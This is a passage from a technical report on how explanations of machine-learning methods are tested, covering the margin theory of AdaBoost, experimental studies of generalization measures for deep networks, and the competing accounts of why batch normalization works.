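which is the weight it gets right minus the weight it gets wrong. The classifier then receives a voting weight of

$$\alpha_t = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+\gamma_t}{1-\gamma_t}.$$

The program multiplies the weight of each misclassified example by $e^{\alpha_t}$ and of each correctly classified one by $e^{-\alpha_t}$, then rescales the weights. A tree that correctly classifies examples carrying 70 percent of the weight has an edge of 0.4 and a voting weight of about 0.42. After the update, the examples it got wrong carry half the total weight instead of 30 percent, so they count for more in training the next tree.

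In *Boosting the Margin*, Schapire, Freund and colleagues (1998) set out to explain why AdaBoost's test error can keep falling after its training error reaches zero. On a letter-recognition benchmark, a single decision tree misclassified 13.8 percent of the test examples. After five rounds of AdaBoost, the combined vote made no mistakes on the training set and misclassified 8.4 percent of the test set. After 1,000 rounds, its test error was down to 3.1 percent, even though the combined classifier contained more than two million tree nodes. This was surprising because the extra rounds made the classifier more complex when there were no training errors left to fix, which should have led to overfitting. An earlier error bound by Freund and Schapire grew with the number of rounds, so it wrongly predicted overfitting.

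Their explanation was that AdaBoost keeps making its votes more decisive after the training errors are gone. They defined the margin of an example as

$$\text{margin}(x, y) = \frac{y\sum_t \alpha_t h_t(x)}{\sum_t \alpha_t},$$

which is 1 if every voter is right, $-1$ if every voter is wrong, and just above 0 if the vote is narrowly correct. On the letter data, 7.7 percent of the training examples had margins below 0.5 after five rounds, and none did after 100. They also proved that, with high probability, every threshold $\theta > 0$ satisfies

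$$P(\text{test error}) \le P_{\text{train}}(\text{margin} \le \theta) + \tilde{O}\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{d}{m\theta^2}}\right),$$

where $m$ is the number of training examples, $d$ measures the complexity of the base classifiers, and $\tilde{O}$ hides constants and logarithms. The number of rounds doesn't appear. The idea of the proof is that when margins are large, a small random sample of the voters would almost always reach the same verdict as all of them, so a vote of 1,000 trees behaves much like a simpler one. Another theorem showed that AdaBoost rapidly reduces the share of small margins as long as every base classifier beats chance by a fixed amount.

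By 1998 the margin explanation had a derivation and had passed the test of measuring the mediator. A rival explanation from the statistician Leo Breiman had done worse on that test. He had proposed that voting works mainly by reducing variance, meaning how much a classifier changes from one training sample to another. But when Schapire and colleagues boosted one-question trees on an artificial dataset called ringnorm, the error fell from 40.6 to 12.2 percent while the variance, by Breiman's own definition, rose from 6.7 to 8.0, so lower variance can't explain that gain. They admitted, however, that their own bound was very loose and became meaningful only with tens of thousands of training examples. The evidence made margins a plausible mediator but didn't establish that raising them further would lower test error further.

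### Breiman's better margins

Breiman (1999), in *Prediction Games and Arcing Algorithms*, tested that by building the method that the explanation seemed to recommend. His algorithm, arc-gv, is AdaBoost with a different voting weight:

$$\alpha_t = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+\gamma_t}{1-\gamma_t} - \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+\rho_t}{1-\rho_t}.$$

Here $\rho_t$ is the smallest margin of any training example so far. If the base classifiers are good enough, $\rho_t$ converges to its largest possible value. Breiman also proved a sharper error bound than the existing ones. In his experiments, arc-gv produced higher margins than AdaBoost but did worse on test data in almost every case. He concluded that the margin explanation was "not complete".

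Schapire and colleagues already knew of similar results when they published. They replied that one of Breiman's datasets, ionosphere, had only 351 examples, much too few for their bound to apply. This reply defends the theorem but weakens the explanation, because if the bound doesn't apply to small datasets, AdaBoost's successes on them don't support the explanation either.

Seven years later, Reyzin and Schapire (2006) gave a better answer in *How Boosting the Margin Can Also Boost Classifier Complexity*. They repeated Breiman's experiment with 500 rounds and got the same result, then examined $d$, the complexity term in the bound. Breiman had tried to hold $d$ fixed by giving every tree exactly 16 leaves, but such a tree can be anywhere from 4 to 15 questions deep. On all five datasets, arc-gv had produced deeper trees, which are more likely to overfit because they make more specialised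 distinctions.

| Dataset | Test error (%): AdaBoost / arc-gv | Smallest margin: AdaBoost / arc-gv | Tree depth: AdaBoost / arc-gv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 2.46 / 3.04 | 0.61 / 0.64 | 7.86 / 9.71 |
| Ionosphere | 3.46 / 7.69 | 0.77 / 0.97 | 7.23 / 8.89 |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 0.96 / 1.76 | 0.88 / 0.95 | 7.41 / 7.47 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 2.04 / 2.38 | 0.49 / 0.53 | 6.70 / 7.39 |
| Splice | 3.18 / 3.45 | 0.42 / 0.46 | 6.67 / 7.12 |

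The comparison was therefore confounded, because arc-gv raised both the margins and the complexity, and the bound allows higher complexity to outweigh higher margins. The individual arc-gv trees also had a larger gap between training and test error than AdaBoost's on every dataset, which fits this account. Complexity had been in the bound since 1998, so nobody had to add it to explain the result. However, Reyzin and Schapire settled on depth as the measure of complexity after arc-gv had failed, although other researchers had suggested it in 2002. The difference in depth also doesn't match the difference in error very well. For the digits 1 and 7, arc-gv's error was nearly double AdaBoost's, but its trees were only 0.06 questions deeper.

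To fix the complexity properly, Reyzin and Schapire repeated the comparison with decision stumps, which are trees with a single split. AdaBoost still had lower test error on four of the five datasets, though often only slightly. But arc-gv no longer had better margins overall. Its minimum margin was usually higher, but AdaBoost's average margin was more than twice as high on every dataset. This result doesn't contradict the 1998 bound, which depends on the whole distribution of margins. It also doesn't confirm that higher margins lower test error when complexity is fixed, because arc-gv hadn't raised the margins as a whole. Reyzin and Schapire looked for a base classifier of constant complexity with which arc-gv would do so, but didn't find one.

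In 2011 Wang, Sugiyama and colleagues proved a bound based on what they called the equilibrium margin, which depends on the distribution of margins, and showed that it is sharper than Breiman's bound for the minimum margin. They also compared AdaBoost with LP-AdaBoost, which keeps the same base classifiers and changes only their voting weights to maximise the minimum margin, so differences in tree depth can't affect the comparison. AdaBoost usually had the larger equilibrium margin and the lower test error. So the minimum margin was probably the wrong mediator, and Breiman was right that maximising it doesn't help.

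Researchers have not settled whether the margin distribution as a whole is the right mediator. Reyzin and Schapire cite work by Mason, Bartlett and Golea in which optimising margins directly improved performance. Other researchers have since used linear programming to improve the margin distribution of an ensemble at fixed complexity, and test performance did not improve. Even so, *Margin-Based Generalization Lower Bounds for Boosted Classifiers* (2019) calls margin theory the most prominent explanation of why AdaBoost generalises. By then, more than twenty years of work had ruled out one version of the explanation and one supposed refutation of it, but had not shown that better margins cause better test results.

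### Testing dozens of theories at once

Boosting researchers argued mostly about one mediator. Researchers studying why deep networks generalise have proposed dozens, known as complexity measures. A complexity measure is a number computed from a trained network and its training data. Lower values are supposed to go with a smaller generalisation gap, which is the difference between test error and training error. Many of these measures come from theorems that bound the gap. Jiang and colleagues point out that nearly all of these bounds are vacuous for realistic networks, meaning that they guarantee only, for example, an error rate below 100 percent. Proving a vacuous bound gives no evidence that its measure explains anything, so Jiang and colleagues tested the measures by experiment.

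*Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* computed about 40 measures on trained networks. The study varied seven hyperparameters, including depth, width, batch size and learning rate. Each took one of three values, which gives $3^7 = 2{,}187$ combinations. The study trained a network with each combination on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. Every run stopped at the same training loss, so that a measure could not do well just by detecting which networks had fitted the data more closely. Repeat runs and a second dataset, of house numbers, brought the total to more than 10,000 networks.

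To score a measure, they took pairs of networks and checked whether the one with the higher measure also had the larger gap. The score runs from $-1$, if the measure always orders the pair wrongly, to $1$, if it always orders the pair correctly. This score can be misleading when several hyperparameters vary together. A measure that depends only on a network's depth and is otherwise random would score 0.362. So they also computed a controlled score, $\Psi$, which compares networks that differ in a single hyperparameter and averages the results over the seven hyperparameters. The depth-only measure scores only 0.11 on $\Psi$.

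In the full CIFAR-10 results, 16 of 39 measures had a negative $\Psi$, and most of those came from theory. (One of them, based on the margins of the network's outputs, has the opposite sign elsewhere in the paper, but its magnitude is only 0.12.) Measures built on the product of the layers' spectral norms, the most that each layer can stretch its input, scored between $-0.43$ and $-0.51$. Theorists had proved that a smaller product guarantees a smaller bound on the gap, but networks with larger products tended to generalise better, whichever hyperparameter changed. The best measure, at 0.516, was a form of sharpness, which is roughly how small a change to the parameters, relative to their size, can spoil the fit to the training data. It was close to a measure that other researchers had proposed on experimental grounds. Jiang and colleagues also derived a bound containing this quantity, and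 the full bound scored $-0.059$.

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, objected to the averaging because it can hide a setting in which a measure is always wrong. They argued that a theory is only as strong as its worst performance over the range it is meant to cover. They trained thousands of networks on the same two datasets and made more than 1.6 million comparisons for 24 measures. Each test compared two settings that differed in one respect, such as three layers or four, with ten networks trained at each setting. They discarded cases in which the difference in generalization was too small to distinguish from noise.

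All 24 measures failed, because each had at least one change of setting for which it predicted the wrong direction in every comparison. This rules them out as universal laws, but it is a harsh standard for an explanation with a limited scope, and the detailed results are more encouraging. Most of the measures were right about the effect of adding training data. One related to sharpness did well when depth went from three layers to four, but failed completely from four to five. Width was hard to test because it barely affected generalization, so only 328 of 4,000 comparisons of settings showed a difference larger than the noise.

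Both studies changed hyperparameters rather than the measures themselves. Hyperparameters can affect a measure and the gap separately, so a good score doesn't show that the measure affects the gap. Dziugaite and colleagues illustrate the problem with the support vector machine, which separates two classes with the flat boundary that lies farthest from the nearest examples. One valid bound on its error is proportional to the norm (the overall size) of its weights. But if you multiply all the weights by ten after training, the bound becomes ten times larger while every prediction stays the same. The norm can be a good indicator because it reflects how the method and the data interacted during training, but it doesn't cause the low error.

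Measures can therefore help predict generalization without explaining it. *Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning* (2020) reports that measures of how well a network represents its inputs scored highly in a competition on predicting generalization. In 2024, *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* still described the many proposed measures as having had "varying levels of success".

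### Narrow explanations and broad theories

An explanation can fit its results perfectly and still be useless elsewhere. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, show this with a parody explanation of two puzzles. In double descent, test error falls as a network gets more parameters, rises as it starts to overfit, and then unexpectedly falls again. In grokking, a network fits its training data early but does badly on test data until much later, when its test accuracy jumps. For the parody, Jeffares and van der Schaar rounded the parameters of such networks to whole numbers and counted the primes, and found that the count tracked test performance in both cases.

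This happens because most parameters start close to zero, and neither 0 nor 1 is prime, so primes appear only as the parameters grow. In the double descent experiment, the number of parameters was also growing. Producing the mediator without the method, by pushing parameters toward prime values, would presumably not help. But the hypothesis fits the curves it was made to explain, so nobody could reject it from those curves alone.

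Jeffares and van der Schaar call this a narrow ad hoc hypothesis, and contrast it with broad explanatory theories, which cover general features of deep learning such as how error depends on model size. They argue that double descent rarely occurs in practice, because ordinary regularization (measures that discourage overfitting, such as stopping training early) tends to remove it. They also argue that it generally doesn't appear in studies of how language models improve with size. An explanation that covers only double descent therefore has little practical value. Double descent is useful mainly because it seemed to contradict the standard account of overfitting, in which error only gets worse once a model is too complex, and so led researchers to revise an idea that practitioners rely on.

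Their argument is about whether an explanation is useful more than whether it is true. They say that explaining the prime-number results by parameter size would be correct but might still be too narrow to matter. Breadth therefore matters for claims about transfer, but it does not replace testing the mechanism. A broad theory that nobody has tested by intervention could be as wrong about a particular method as the prime-number hypothesis.

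They consider the objection that nobody can know in advance which explanations will prove useful. They reply that such guesses are noisy but better than chance, and that funding bodies and researchers already rely on them to choose projects. They also concede that a narrow explanation can be valuable by itself when the effect matters in practice. For example, engineers often average the outputs of separately trained networks, and researchers have several partial explanations of why this works so well.

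Dziugaite and colleagues argue that a theory with known limits may also lead to a more general one, once researchers understand why it fails where it does. That happened to some extent with margins. Breiman's failure with the minimum margin led researchers to study the whole distribution of margins and the complexity of the trees, and that work produced the later bounds.

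## Why does batch normalization work?

Batch normalization rescales each activation in a network using its mean and variance over the current batch. Ioffe and Szegedy introduced it in *Batch Normalization* (2015) and argued that it works by reducing what they called internal covariate shift. The method became a default part of image networks, and most researchers accepted this explanation for about three years. Experiments in 2018 produced strong evidence against the explanation, and theorists have since proposed several other explanations, some with proofs.

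### What the method does

A batch normalization layer usually sits between the linear part of a layer and its nonlinearity, so it acts on the entries of $Wx$. Take one of these entries and call its values on the $m$ examples in the batch $y_1, \dots, y_m$. The layer computes

$$\hat{y}_i = \frac{y_i - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}}, \qquad z_i = \gamma \hat{y}_i + \beta,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the $m$ values, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The network learns $\gamma$ and $\beta$ along with its other parameters, so it can restore a different mean and spread if that lowers the loss.

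Suppose a batch has four examples with values 2, 4, 6 and 8. Their mean and variance are both 5, so the layer subtracts 5 from each value and divides by $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$. The results are $-1.34$, $-0.45$, $0.45$ and $1.34$. If $\gamma = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, the next step receives $-1.68$, $0.11$, $1.89$ and $3.68$.

Adding 100 to all four original values, or multiplying them all by ten, would have given the same output. Multiplying the weights $W$ by a positive number $a$ therefore doesn't change the function the network computes. Ioffe and Szegedy showed that the gradient for those weights is then divided by $a$. Weights that have grown large get smaller updates, which limits their growth.

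The gradient has to account for the normalization. Otherwise, gradient descent can keep raising a constant $b$ that the layer adds to every value, while the normalization subtracts each increase and the loss stays the same. When Ioffe and Szegedy computed the mean and variance outside the gradient step, training diverged. After training, the network replaces the batch statistics with fixed averages, so that its output for one image doesn't depend on which other images are in the batch.

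### Internal covariate shift

In statistics, covariate shift is a change in the distribution of a system's inputs, for example between training and use. Ioffe and Szegedy applied the idea to the layers within a network. Each layer learns from the outputs of the layers below it. Because those layers are also learning, the layer's inputs keep changing and it has to keep readjusting. The problem should be worse with the sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-x})$, an older nonlinearity that is almost flat for large positive or negative inputs. If the inputs drift into these flat regions, the gradient nearly vanishes and learning slows down. Fixing the mean and variance of each layer's inputs should reduce both problems.

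In this account, batch normalization helps by keeping the inputs to each layer stable. Ioffe and Szegedy measured this stability in a small sigmoid network trained to recognise handwritten digits. They plotted the inputs to one typical unit in the last hidden layer over the course of training, and found that their distribution shifted much less with normalization. The normalized network was also more accurate. This was the weakest of the tests described in the previous section.

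Batch normalization became standard because of its results on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Ioffe and Szegedy added it to Inception, a leading image network.

| Network | Training steps to reach 72.2% accuracy | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Inception | 31.0 million | 72.2% |
| With batch normalization only | 13.3 million | 72.7% |
| With other changes and 5 times the learning rate | 2.1 million | 73.0% |
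| With other changes and 30 times the learning rate | 2.7 million | 74.8% |

They also combined six normalized networks, and the right label was missing from the combined model's five best guesses for 4.9 percent of images. This top-5 error was lower than the best published result and the estimated error of human raters.

The paper's headline figure, 14 times fewer training steps, comes from the third row of the table. That network was also trained without dropout, with a weaker penalty on large weights, a learning rate that fell faster and more thorough shuffling of the examples. Normalization by itself cut the number of steps by a little more than half. It also contributed to the rest of the reduction by making a higher learning rate usable, since the original Inception diverged at five times its usual rate.

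Other researchers soon treated the explanation as settled, a habit that Lipton and Steinhardt complained about. In *Normalization Propagation*, Arpit, Zhou and colleagues (2016) wrote that Ioffe and Szegedy had "identified an important problem". They designed a new normalization method to remove internal covariate shift without batch statistics.

### Shifting the inputs on purpose

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, tested the explanation by keeping batch normalization while disturbing the factor through which it was supposed to work. They trained a VGG network, an image classifier with a plain stack of layers, on CIFAR-10. The network trained faster with batch normalization and reached a test accuracy of 83 percent, compared with 80 percent without it.

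They then added noise after every normalization layer. At each training step, they picked a new shift between $-0.5$ and $0.5$ and a new scaling factor between 1 and 1.25 for each unit, varied both slightly from one example to the next, and applied them to the normalized activations. The next layer's inputs therefore jumped in mean and variance at every step and were less stable than those in a network without normalization.

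The normalized network with added noise trained almost as well as the one without it, and much better than the unnormalized network. When Santurkar and colleagues added the same amount of noise to the unnormalized network, it failed to train, so the noise was strong enough to matter. The next normalization layer might remove part of each disturbance, but normalization would then help by making the network tolerate unstable inputs, whereas the original account says it helps by keeping the inputs stable.

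Santurkar and colleagues also considered whether the original idea might hold under a better definition. Ioffe and Szegedy worried that changes in the lower layers would alter the optimization problem for a layer above them. For gradient descent, the natural measure of this is how much the layer's gradient changes. Let $G$ be the gradient for one layer at some step, and let $G'$ be the gradient for the same layer and the same batch after the layers below it have been updated. Santurkar and colleagues defined internal covariate shift as the distance $\lVert G - G' \rVert$, and they also measured the angle between the two gradients.

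In the VGG network, the shift was about as large with normalization as without it, and sometimes larger. A cleaner test used 25-layer linear networks trained to reproduce multiplication by a random $10 \times 10$ matrix. Each step used all 1,000 training examples, so there was no sampling noise. Without normalization, there was almost no shift at any point in training. With it, $G$ and $G'$ were almost uncorrelated, so normalization had increased the shift under this definition, yet the normalized network trained far better.

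In the same year, *Understanding Batch Normalization* (Bjorck, Gomes and colleagues, 2018) gave another reason to doubt that batch normalization works by reducing internal covariate shift. Earlier researchers had found a way to choose starting weights so that every layer's outputs begin at the right scale. Nothing keeps the outputs at that scale once training starts, so covariate shift remains, yet these networks lost relatively little performance compared with batch-normalized ones. Bjorck and colleagues complain that internal covariate shift is defined too vaguely to be easily falsified, though they don't deny that it exists. That vagueness may help explain why the idea lasted as long as it did.

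### A smoother loss

Santurkar and colleagues proposed that batch normalization works by making the loss smoother rather than by reducing covariate shift. If the slope changes quickly along the path of a gradient step, a large step can lead to a much higher loss. A loss is $L$-Lipschitz if it never changes by more than $L$ per unit of distance, and $\beta$-smooth if its gradient never changes by more than $\beta$ per unit of distance. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the one in the normalization formula.) Smaller values of $L$ and $\beta$ mean that the gradient remains a good guide over longer steps.

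To measure smoothness, they stopped at points during training, moved different distances along the gradient, and recorded how the loss and the gradient changed. In the VGG network, the gradient changed far less with normalization, by a factor of nearly 100 early in training. They also proved that normalization has an effect of this kind. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to one unit's outputs in a network without normalization, with one entry for each of the $m$ examples in the batch. If someone adds a normalization layer after that unit, the new gradient $\hat{g}$ satisfies

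$$\lVert \hat{g} \rVert^2 \le \frac{\gamma^2}{\sigma^2}\left(\lVert g \rVert^2 - \frac{1}{m}\Big(\sum_i g_i\Big)^2 - \frac{1}{m}\Big(\sum_i g_i \hat{y}_i\Big)^2\right).$$

The two subtracted terms come from the invariances in the worked example. Adding the same amount to all four values changed nothing, so the loss has no slope in that direction, and normalization removes that part of the gradient. Stretching the values away from their mean also changed nothing, which accounts for the other term. If the original gradient for the four values is $(1, 0, 0, 0)$, its squared length is 1. The common part accounts for 0.25 of this and the stretching part for 0.45, leaving 0.30, which is the squared length of the new gradient when $\gamma = \sigma$.

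The theorem compares two networks with identical weights at one moment of training, one of which has a single extra normalization layer. It holds $\gamma$ and $\beta$ constant and assumes that the later layers send back the same gradient in both networks. This is exactly true when $\gamma$ and $\beta$ restore the original mean and spread, because the later layers then receive the same inputs. If $\gamma$ is larger than $\sigma$, the factor in front can outweigh the subtractions, though Santurkar and colleagues report that $\sigma$ tends to be large in practice. A companion theorem on curvature needs further conditions, and the result for the weights is only a worst-case bound over possible inputs.

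Kohler, Daneshmand and colleagues (2018), in *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization*, objected that an effect like this could at best make gradient descent faster by a constant factor, without changing how the number of steps grows as the required accuracy increases. They also objected that the analysis looks at only one direction at each point, while the shape of a loss depends on all directions.

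Santurkar and colleagues also tried other ways of smoothing the loss, replacing the standard deviation in the batch normalization formula with other measures of size, such as the average absolute value. Networks with these variants had about as smooth a loss and trained about as well as networks with batch normalization, even though their layer inputs shifted more than in an unnormalized network. This is further evidence against the covariate shift explanation. It is weaker evidence for the smoothness explanation, because the variants share batch normalization's other properties, including that rescaling a layer's weights does not change its normalized output.

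### Measuring the curvature directly

Santurkar and colleagues avoided residual networks, which they suspected of having some of the same benefits as batch normalization. A residual network, or ResNet, is a stack of blocks that each add the output of a few layers to the block's input. The skip connection carries the input forward unchanged, and the layers form the residual branch. Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2019) tested the smoothness account on these networks in *PyHessian*.

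The program PyHessian measures the curvature of the loss using the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. A network with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries, too many to write down. But a program can multiply the Hessian by a vector $v$ with about as much computation as one gradient takes. If the entries of $v$ are randomly $+1$ or $-1$, the average of $v^\top H v$ over many draws approximates the trace of the Hessian, the sum of the curvatures in all directions. PyHessian also estimates the curvature in the steepest direction and the full range of curvatures.

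Yao and colleagues trained ResNets of several depths on CIFAR-10 with and without batch normalization, choosing the best learning rate for each. In the 32-layer and 38-layer networks, removing normalization raised the curvature, as the smoothness account predicts. The Hessian trace, which sums the curvature over all directions, reached about 10,000 in the 32-layer network, compared with 2,000 with normalization. In the 20-layer network, removing normalization lowered the trace, and the curvature in the most curved direction was about 100 instead of 150.

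| Layers | Test accuracy with normalization | Test accuracy without | Curvature after removing normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 92.01% | 87.27% | Lower |
| 32 | 92.05% | 66.57% | Higher |
| 38 | 92.37% | 53.65% | Higher |
| 56 | 93.59% | Failed to train | No result |

In the 20-layer network, normalization added nearly five points of accuracy while making the loss more sharply curved. Early in training, the network without normalization entered a region where the loss was nearly flat in a great many directions, and it stayed there until about the thirtieth pass through the data. A flat loss can be harder to train on because a gradient close to zero gives little indication of which way to go. Yao and colleagues also pointed out that the smoothness theorem covers one layer at a time and ignores interactions between layers, so it does not imply that the whole network's loss is smoother.

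The 20-layer result counts against the simple claim that batch normalization works by lowering curvature everywhere, but it doesn't rule out a version of the claim that allows for the size of the weights. Doubling the weights that feed a normalization layer leaves the network's outputs unchanged and cuts the curvature with respect to those weights to a quarter. The raw curvature of a normalized network therefore depends partly on how large its weights are, so it can't be compared directly with the curvature of an unnormalized network. Santurkar and colleagues' measurements of smoothness have the same problem.

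### Larger learning rates

Bjorck and colleagues argued that batch normalization helps mainly by allowing larger learning rates. They trained a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. With normalization, the network trained at a learning rate of 0.1 in 165 passes through the data. Without it, they had to cut the learning rate to 0.0001, training took about 2,400 passes, and the final accuracy was lower.

The normalized network was also trained at a learning rate of 0.0001, to test whether the learning rate explained its advantage. It did no better than the unnormalized one. At 0.003, its accuracy fell between the two extremes. Batch normalization's advantage therefore disappeared when the learning rate was held fixed.

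Bjorck and colleagues attributed the higher accuracy to noise in SGD. They showed that the expected squared error in an SGD step is at most $\alpha^2 C / |B|$, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $|B|$ is the batch size and $C$ measures how much the gradients of individual examples disagree. Raising the learning rate therefore makes each step noisier, and many researchers believe this noise helps training avoid sharp minima that do badly on new data.

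The unnormalized network couldn't use a large learning rate because its activations grew with depth, and a single large update could make them explode in the later layers. Before training, the network predicted the same class for almost every image, so the gradients for different images pointed in the same direction and added up to a very large update. Putting a single normalization layer at the end of the network fixed much of this. That version could use learning rates up to 0.03 and reached 90.1 percent accuracy, achieving about two-thirds of the gain from normalizing every layer.

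De and Smith (2020), in *Batch Normalization Biases Residual Blocks Towards the Identity Function in Deep Networks*, disputed that larger learning rates are the main benefit. They trained a 16-layer residual network with many batch sizes and searched for the best learning rate for each. When batches were small, the best rate was about the same with and without normalization, and well below the largest rate at which training was stable. The normalized network still had lower training loss and higher test accuracy. Being able to train stably at larger learning rates helped only when batches were large.

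The two experiments differ mainly in the depth of their networks. At 110 layers, the unnormalized network could train only at a learning rate so low that a normalized network also did badly at that rate. At 16 layers, both networks could use sensible rates, so there was little for Bjorck and colleagues' explanation to account for. Their experiment shows that the benefit of normalization in a very deep network required a workable learning rate, but it does not show what makes such a rate possible.

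### Length and direction

Kohler and colleagues started from the fact that a normalized unit ignores the length of its weight vector. If the inputs have mean zero and covariance matrix $S$, the unit behaves as if its weights were

$$\tilde{w} = g\,\frac{w}{\sqrt{w^\top S w}},$$

where $g$ plays the role of $\gamma$. Now $w$ determines only the direction of the weights and $g$ determines only their length, so training can adjust the two separately.

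Batch normalization separates the length of a unit's weight vector from its direction, which can provably make training much faster when the data are Gaussian. With such data, for a single unit that separates two classes, every point where the gradient is zero lies on one line through the origin, which is the same for a wide range of loss functions. Finding the line's direction is as easy as solving a least squares problem, and then only the length has to be found. With length and direction separated, the number of gradient computations needed to bring the gradient down to size $\varepsilon$ grows like $\log^2(1/\varepsilon)$, while the standard guarantee for gradient descent grows like $1/\varepsilon^2$. For $\varepsilon = 0.001$, ignoring constants, that is about 48 computations instead of a million.

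The algorithm in the theorem differs from ordinary batch normalization. It searches for the best length after every change of direction and adjusts its step size, whereas ordinary batch normalization takes one fixed-size gradient step on both length and direction. Kohler and colleagues compared the two on artificial data and on a real dataset. Their algorithm was faster than gradient descent, but ordinary batch normalization performed about the same as gradient descent. They concluded that separating length from direction doesn't deliver the full benefit on its own. The proof is sound and may be a good reason to use their algorithm, but the experiment suggests that it explains little of the success of ordinary batch normalization.

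The separation might matter more in networks with several layers. In a normalized network with six hidden layers trained on CIFAR-10, Kohler and colleagues found that the middle layer's gradients depended less and less on the layers above it as training went on, while the dependence remained high in an unnormalized network. They admit they couldn't isolate this from the method's other effects.

### Very deep networks

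Ioffe and Szegedy had also conjectured that normalization would keep gradients at a steady size as they pass back through the layers. In *A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization* (2019), Yang, Pennington and colleagues proved that in normalized networks without skip connections, gradients instead grow exponentially on their way back at the start of training, with nearly every nonlinearity in common use. Their proof relies on the fact that in a very wide network with random weights, each layer's outputs for a batch follow a Gaussian distribution. This lets theorists calculate how the distribution's covariance matrix changes from one layer to the next, and Yang and colleagues also calculated how the gradients change.

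For the common nonlinearity $\max(0, z)$ and large batches, the squared length of the gradient grows by a factor of $\pi/(\pi - 1) \approx 1.47$ per layer, or about 200 million over 50 layers. Normalization causes this growth, and no choice of starting weight scale prevents it. The theory predicted that very deep normalized networks of this kind wouldn't train, and in experiments on handwritten digits, networks deeper than about 50 layers failed to train.

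Shallower networks train despite this, and Yang and colleagues explained why. The exploding gradients make some weights very large in the first step. Since a normalized layer with larger weights has smaller gradients, the gradients even out almost immediately. In networks that are too deep, this correction overshoots, and the lowest layers then hardly change.

The theory also predicted how to train deeper networks. Gradients grow most slowly when the nonlinearity is close to linear, and Yang and colleagues could train deeper networks when they adjusted $\gamma$ and $\beta$ to bring it closer to linear. In a linear network with batch size $B$, gradients grow by a factor of only $(B-2)/(B-3)$ per layer. Santurkar and colleagues' 25-layer linear networks used batches of 1,000, which would give total growth of about 2.5 percent. Those networks were therefore poorly suited to revealing this problem,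 although they were also much narrower than the theory assumes.

Engineers nevertheless train normalized ResNets with hundreds of layers, so skip connections must make the difference. De and Smith explained how by tracking the variance of the activations through a ResNet with random weights. Without normalization, each residual branch's output has as much variance as its input. Adding that output to the input doubles the variance, so it reaches $2^\ell$ after $\ell$ blocks, and every block changes its input a great deal.

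Normalizing the branch gives its output a variance of about 1, however large its input is. Each block therefore adds only about 1 to the variance on the skip path, so that variance is about $\ell$ at block $\ell$. The branch contributes a fraction $1/(\ell + 1)$ of the variance of the block's output, or about 1 percent at the hundredth block. At the start of training, most blocks in a deep network thus pass their input along almost unchanged, and the signal and the gradient can travel through hundreds of them. In effect, normalization shrinks the branches by a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$ in a network with $d$ blocks.

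### Replacing batch normalization

If batch normalization makes deep ResNets trainable by shrinking the residual branches, any other way of shrinking them should work too. De and Smith removed the normalization layers and multiplied the output of each branch by a single trainable number $\alpha$. They call this SkipInit, and it takes one line of code. According to their theory, deep networks should train if $\alpha$ starts at $1/\sqrt{d}$ or below. They tested it on CIFAR-10 with ResNets of up to 1,000 layers.

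| Version | Accuracy, 16 layers | Accuracy, 100 layers | Accuracy, 1,000 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalization | 93.5% | 94.7% | 94.6% |
| SkipInit, $\alpha$ starts at 0 | 93.3% | 94.2% | 94.3% |
| SkipInit, $\alpha$ starts at $1/\sqrt{d}$ | 93.0% | 94.2% | 94.2% |
| SkipInit, $\alpha$ starts at 1 | 93.0% | Failed | Failed |
| Output of each block divided by $\sqrt{2}$ | 92.4% | 88.9% | Failed |

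The last row shows that batch normalization does more than prevent activations from exploding. Dividing by $\sqrt{2}$ stops the variance from growing but leaves each branch as strong as its skip connection. If stopping the growth were enough, this version should have trained at every depth, and it didn't. In the reverse test, De and Smith kept normalization but moved it to places where it no longer shrinks the branches, such as the skip path. Those networks also failed at large depths.

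This evidence is much stronger than the evidence for any rival account. The theory gave a specific threshold for $\alpha$ before the tests. The mediator produced most of the benefit without batch normalization, and the benefit disappeared when batch normalization was used without the mediator. SkipInit also does nothing to stabilize the distribution of each layer's inputs, so its success is further evidence against the internal covariate shift account.

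SkipInit was still 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points less accurate than batch normalization at every depth in the table, even though its training losses were similar. With batches of up to about 1,000 examples, its training loss was lower in the 16-layer network. The accuracy gap therefore seems to come from how well the networks handle new images. Ioffe and Szegedy suggested a possible reason in 2015. The output for each training image depends on which other images are in its batch, and this randomness may discourage overfitting. Batch normalization also kept a clear advantage with very large batches, where Santurkar's and Bjorck's groups would expect smoothness and large learning rates to matter most.

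### Which accounts can be true together

The internal covariate shift explanation has failed in both forms that anyone has measured. Networks train well even when their layer inputs are unstable, and batch normalization can increase the shift in the gradients. The conjecture that normalization keeps gradients at a steady size is false for plain networks at the start of training. The claim that normalization always makes the loss smoother is at least doubtful after the 20-layer result, though normalization may do so in plain networks like VGG and in deeper ResNets.

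The other accounts mostly don't contradict each other, because they concern different networks. Yang's group and De and Smith agree that normalization doesn't make very deep networks trainable without skip connections. The learning-rate account is also compatible with this, if shrunken branches help a 110-layer ResNet tolerate a learning rate of 0.1. But De and Smith reject the further claim that large learning rates are the main benefit of normalization in every residual network.

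The smoothness, length-direction and branch-shrinking accounts all come with proofs, but only one passed the replacement test. This suggests that capable theorists can often derive a benefit from a mechanism that contributes little to it. In this report's earlier worked example, the probability of finding a derivation for a false mechanism was 0.6, which doesn't look too high for batch normalization.

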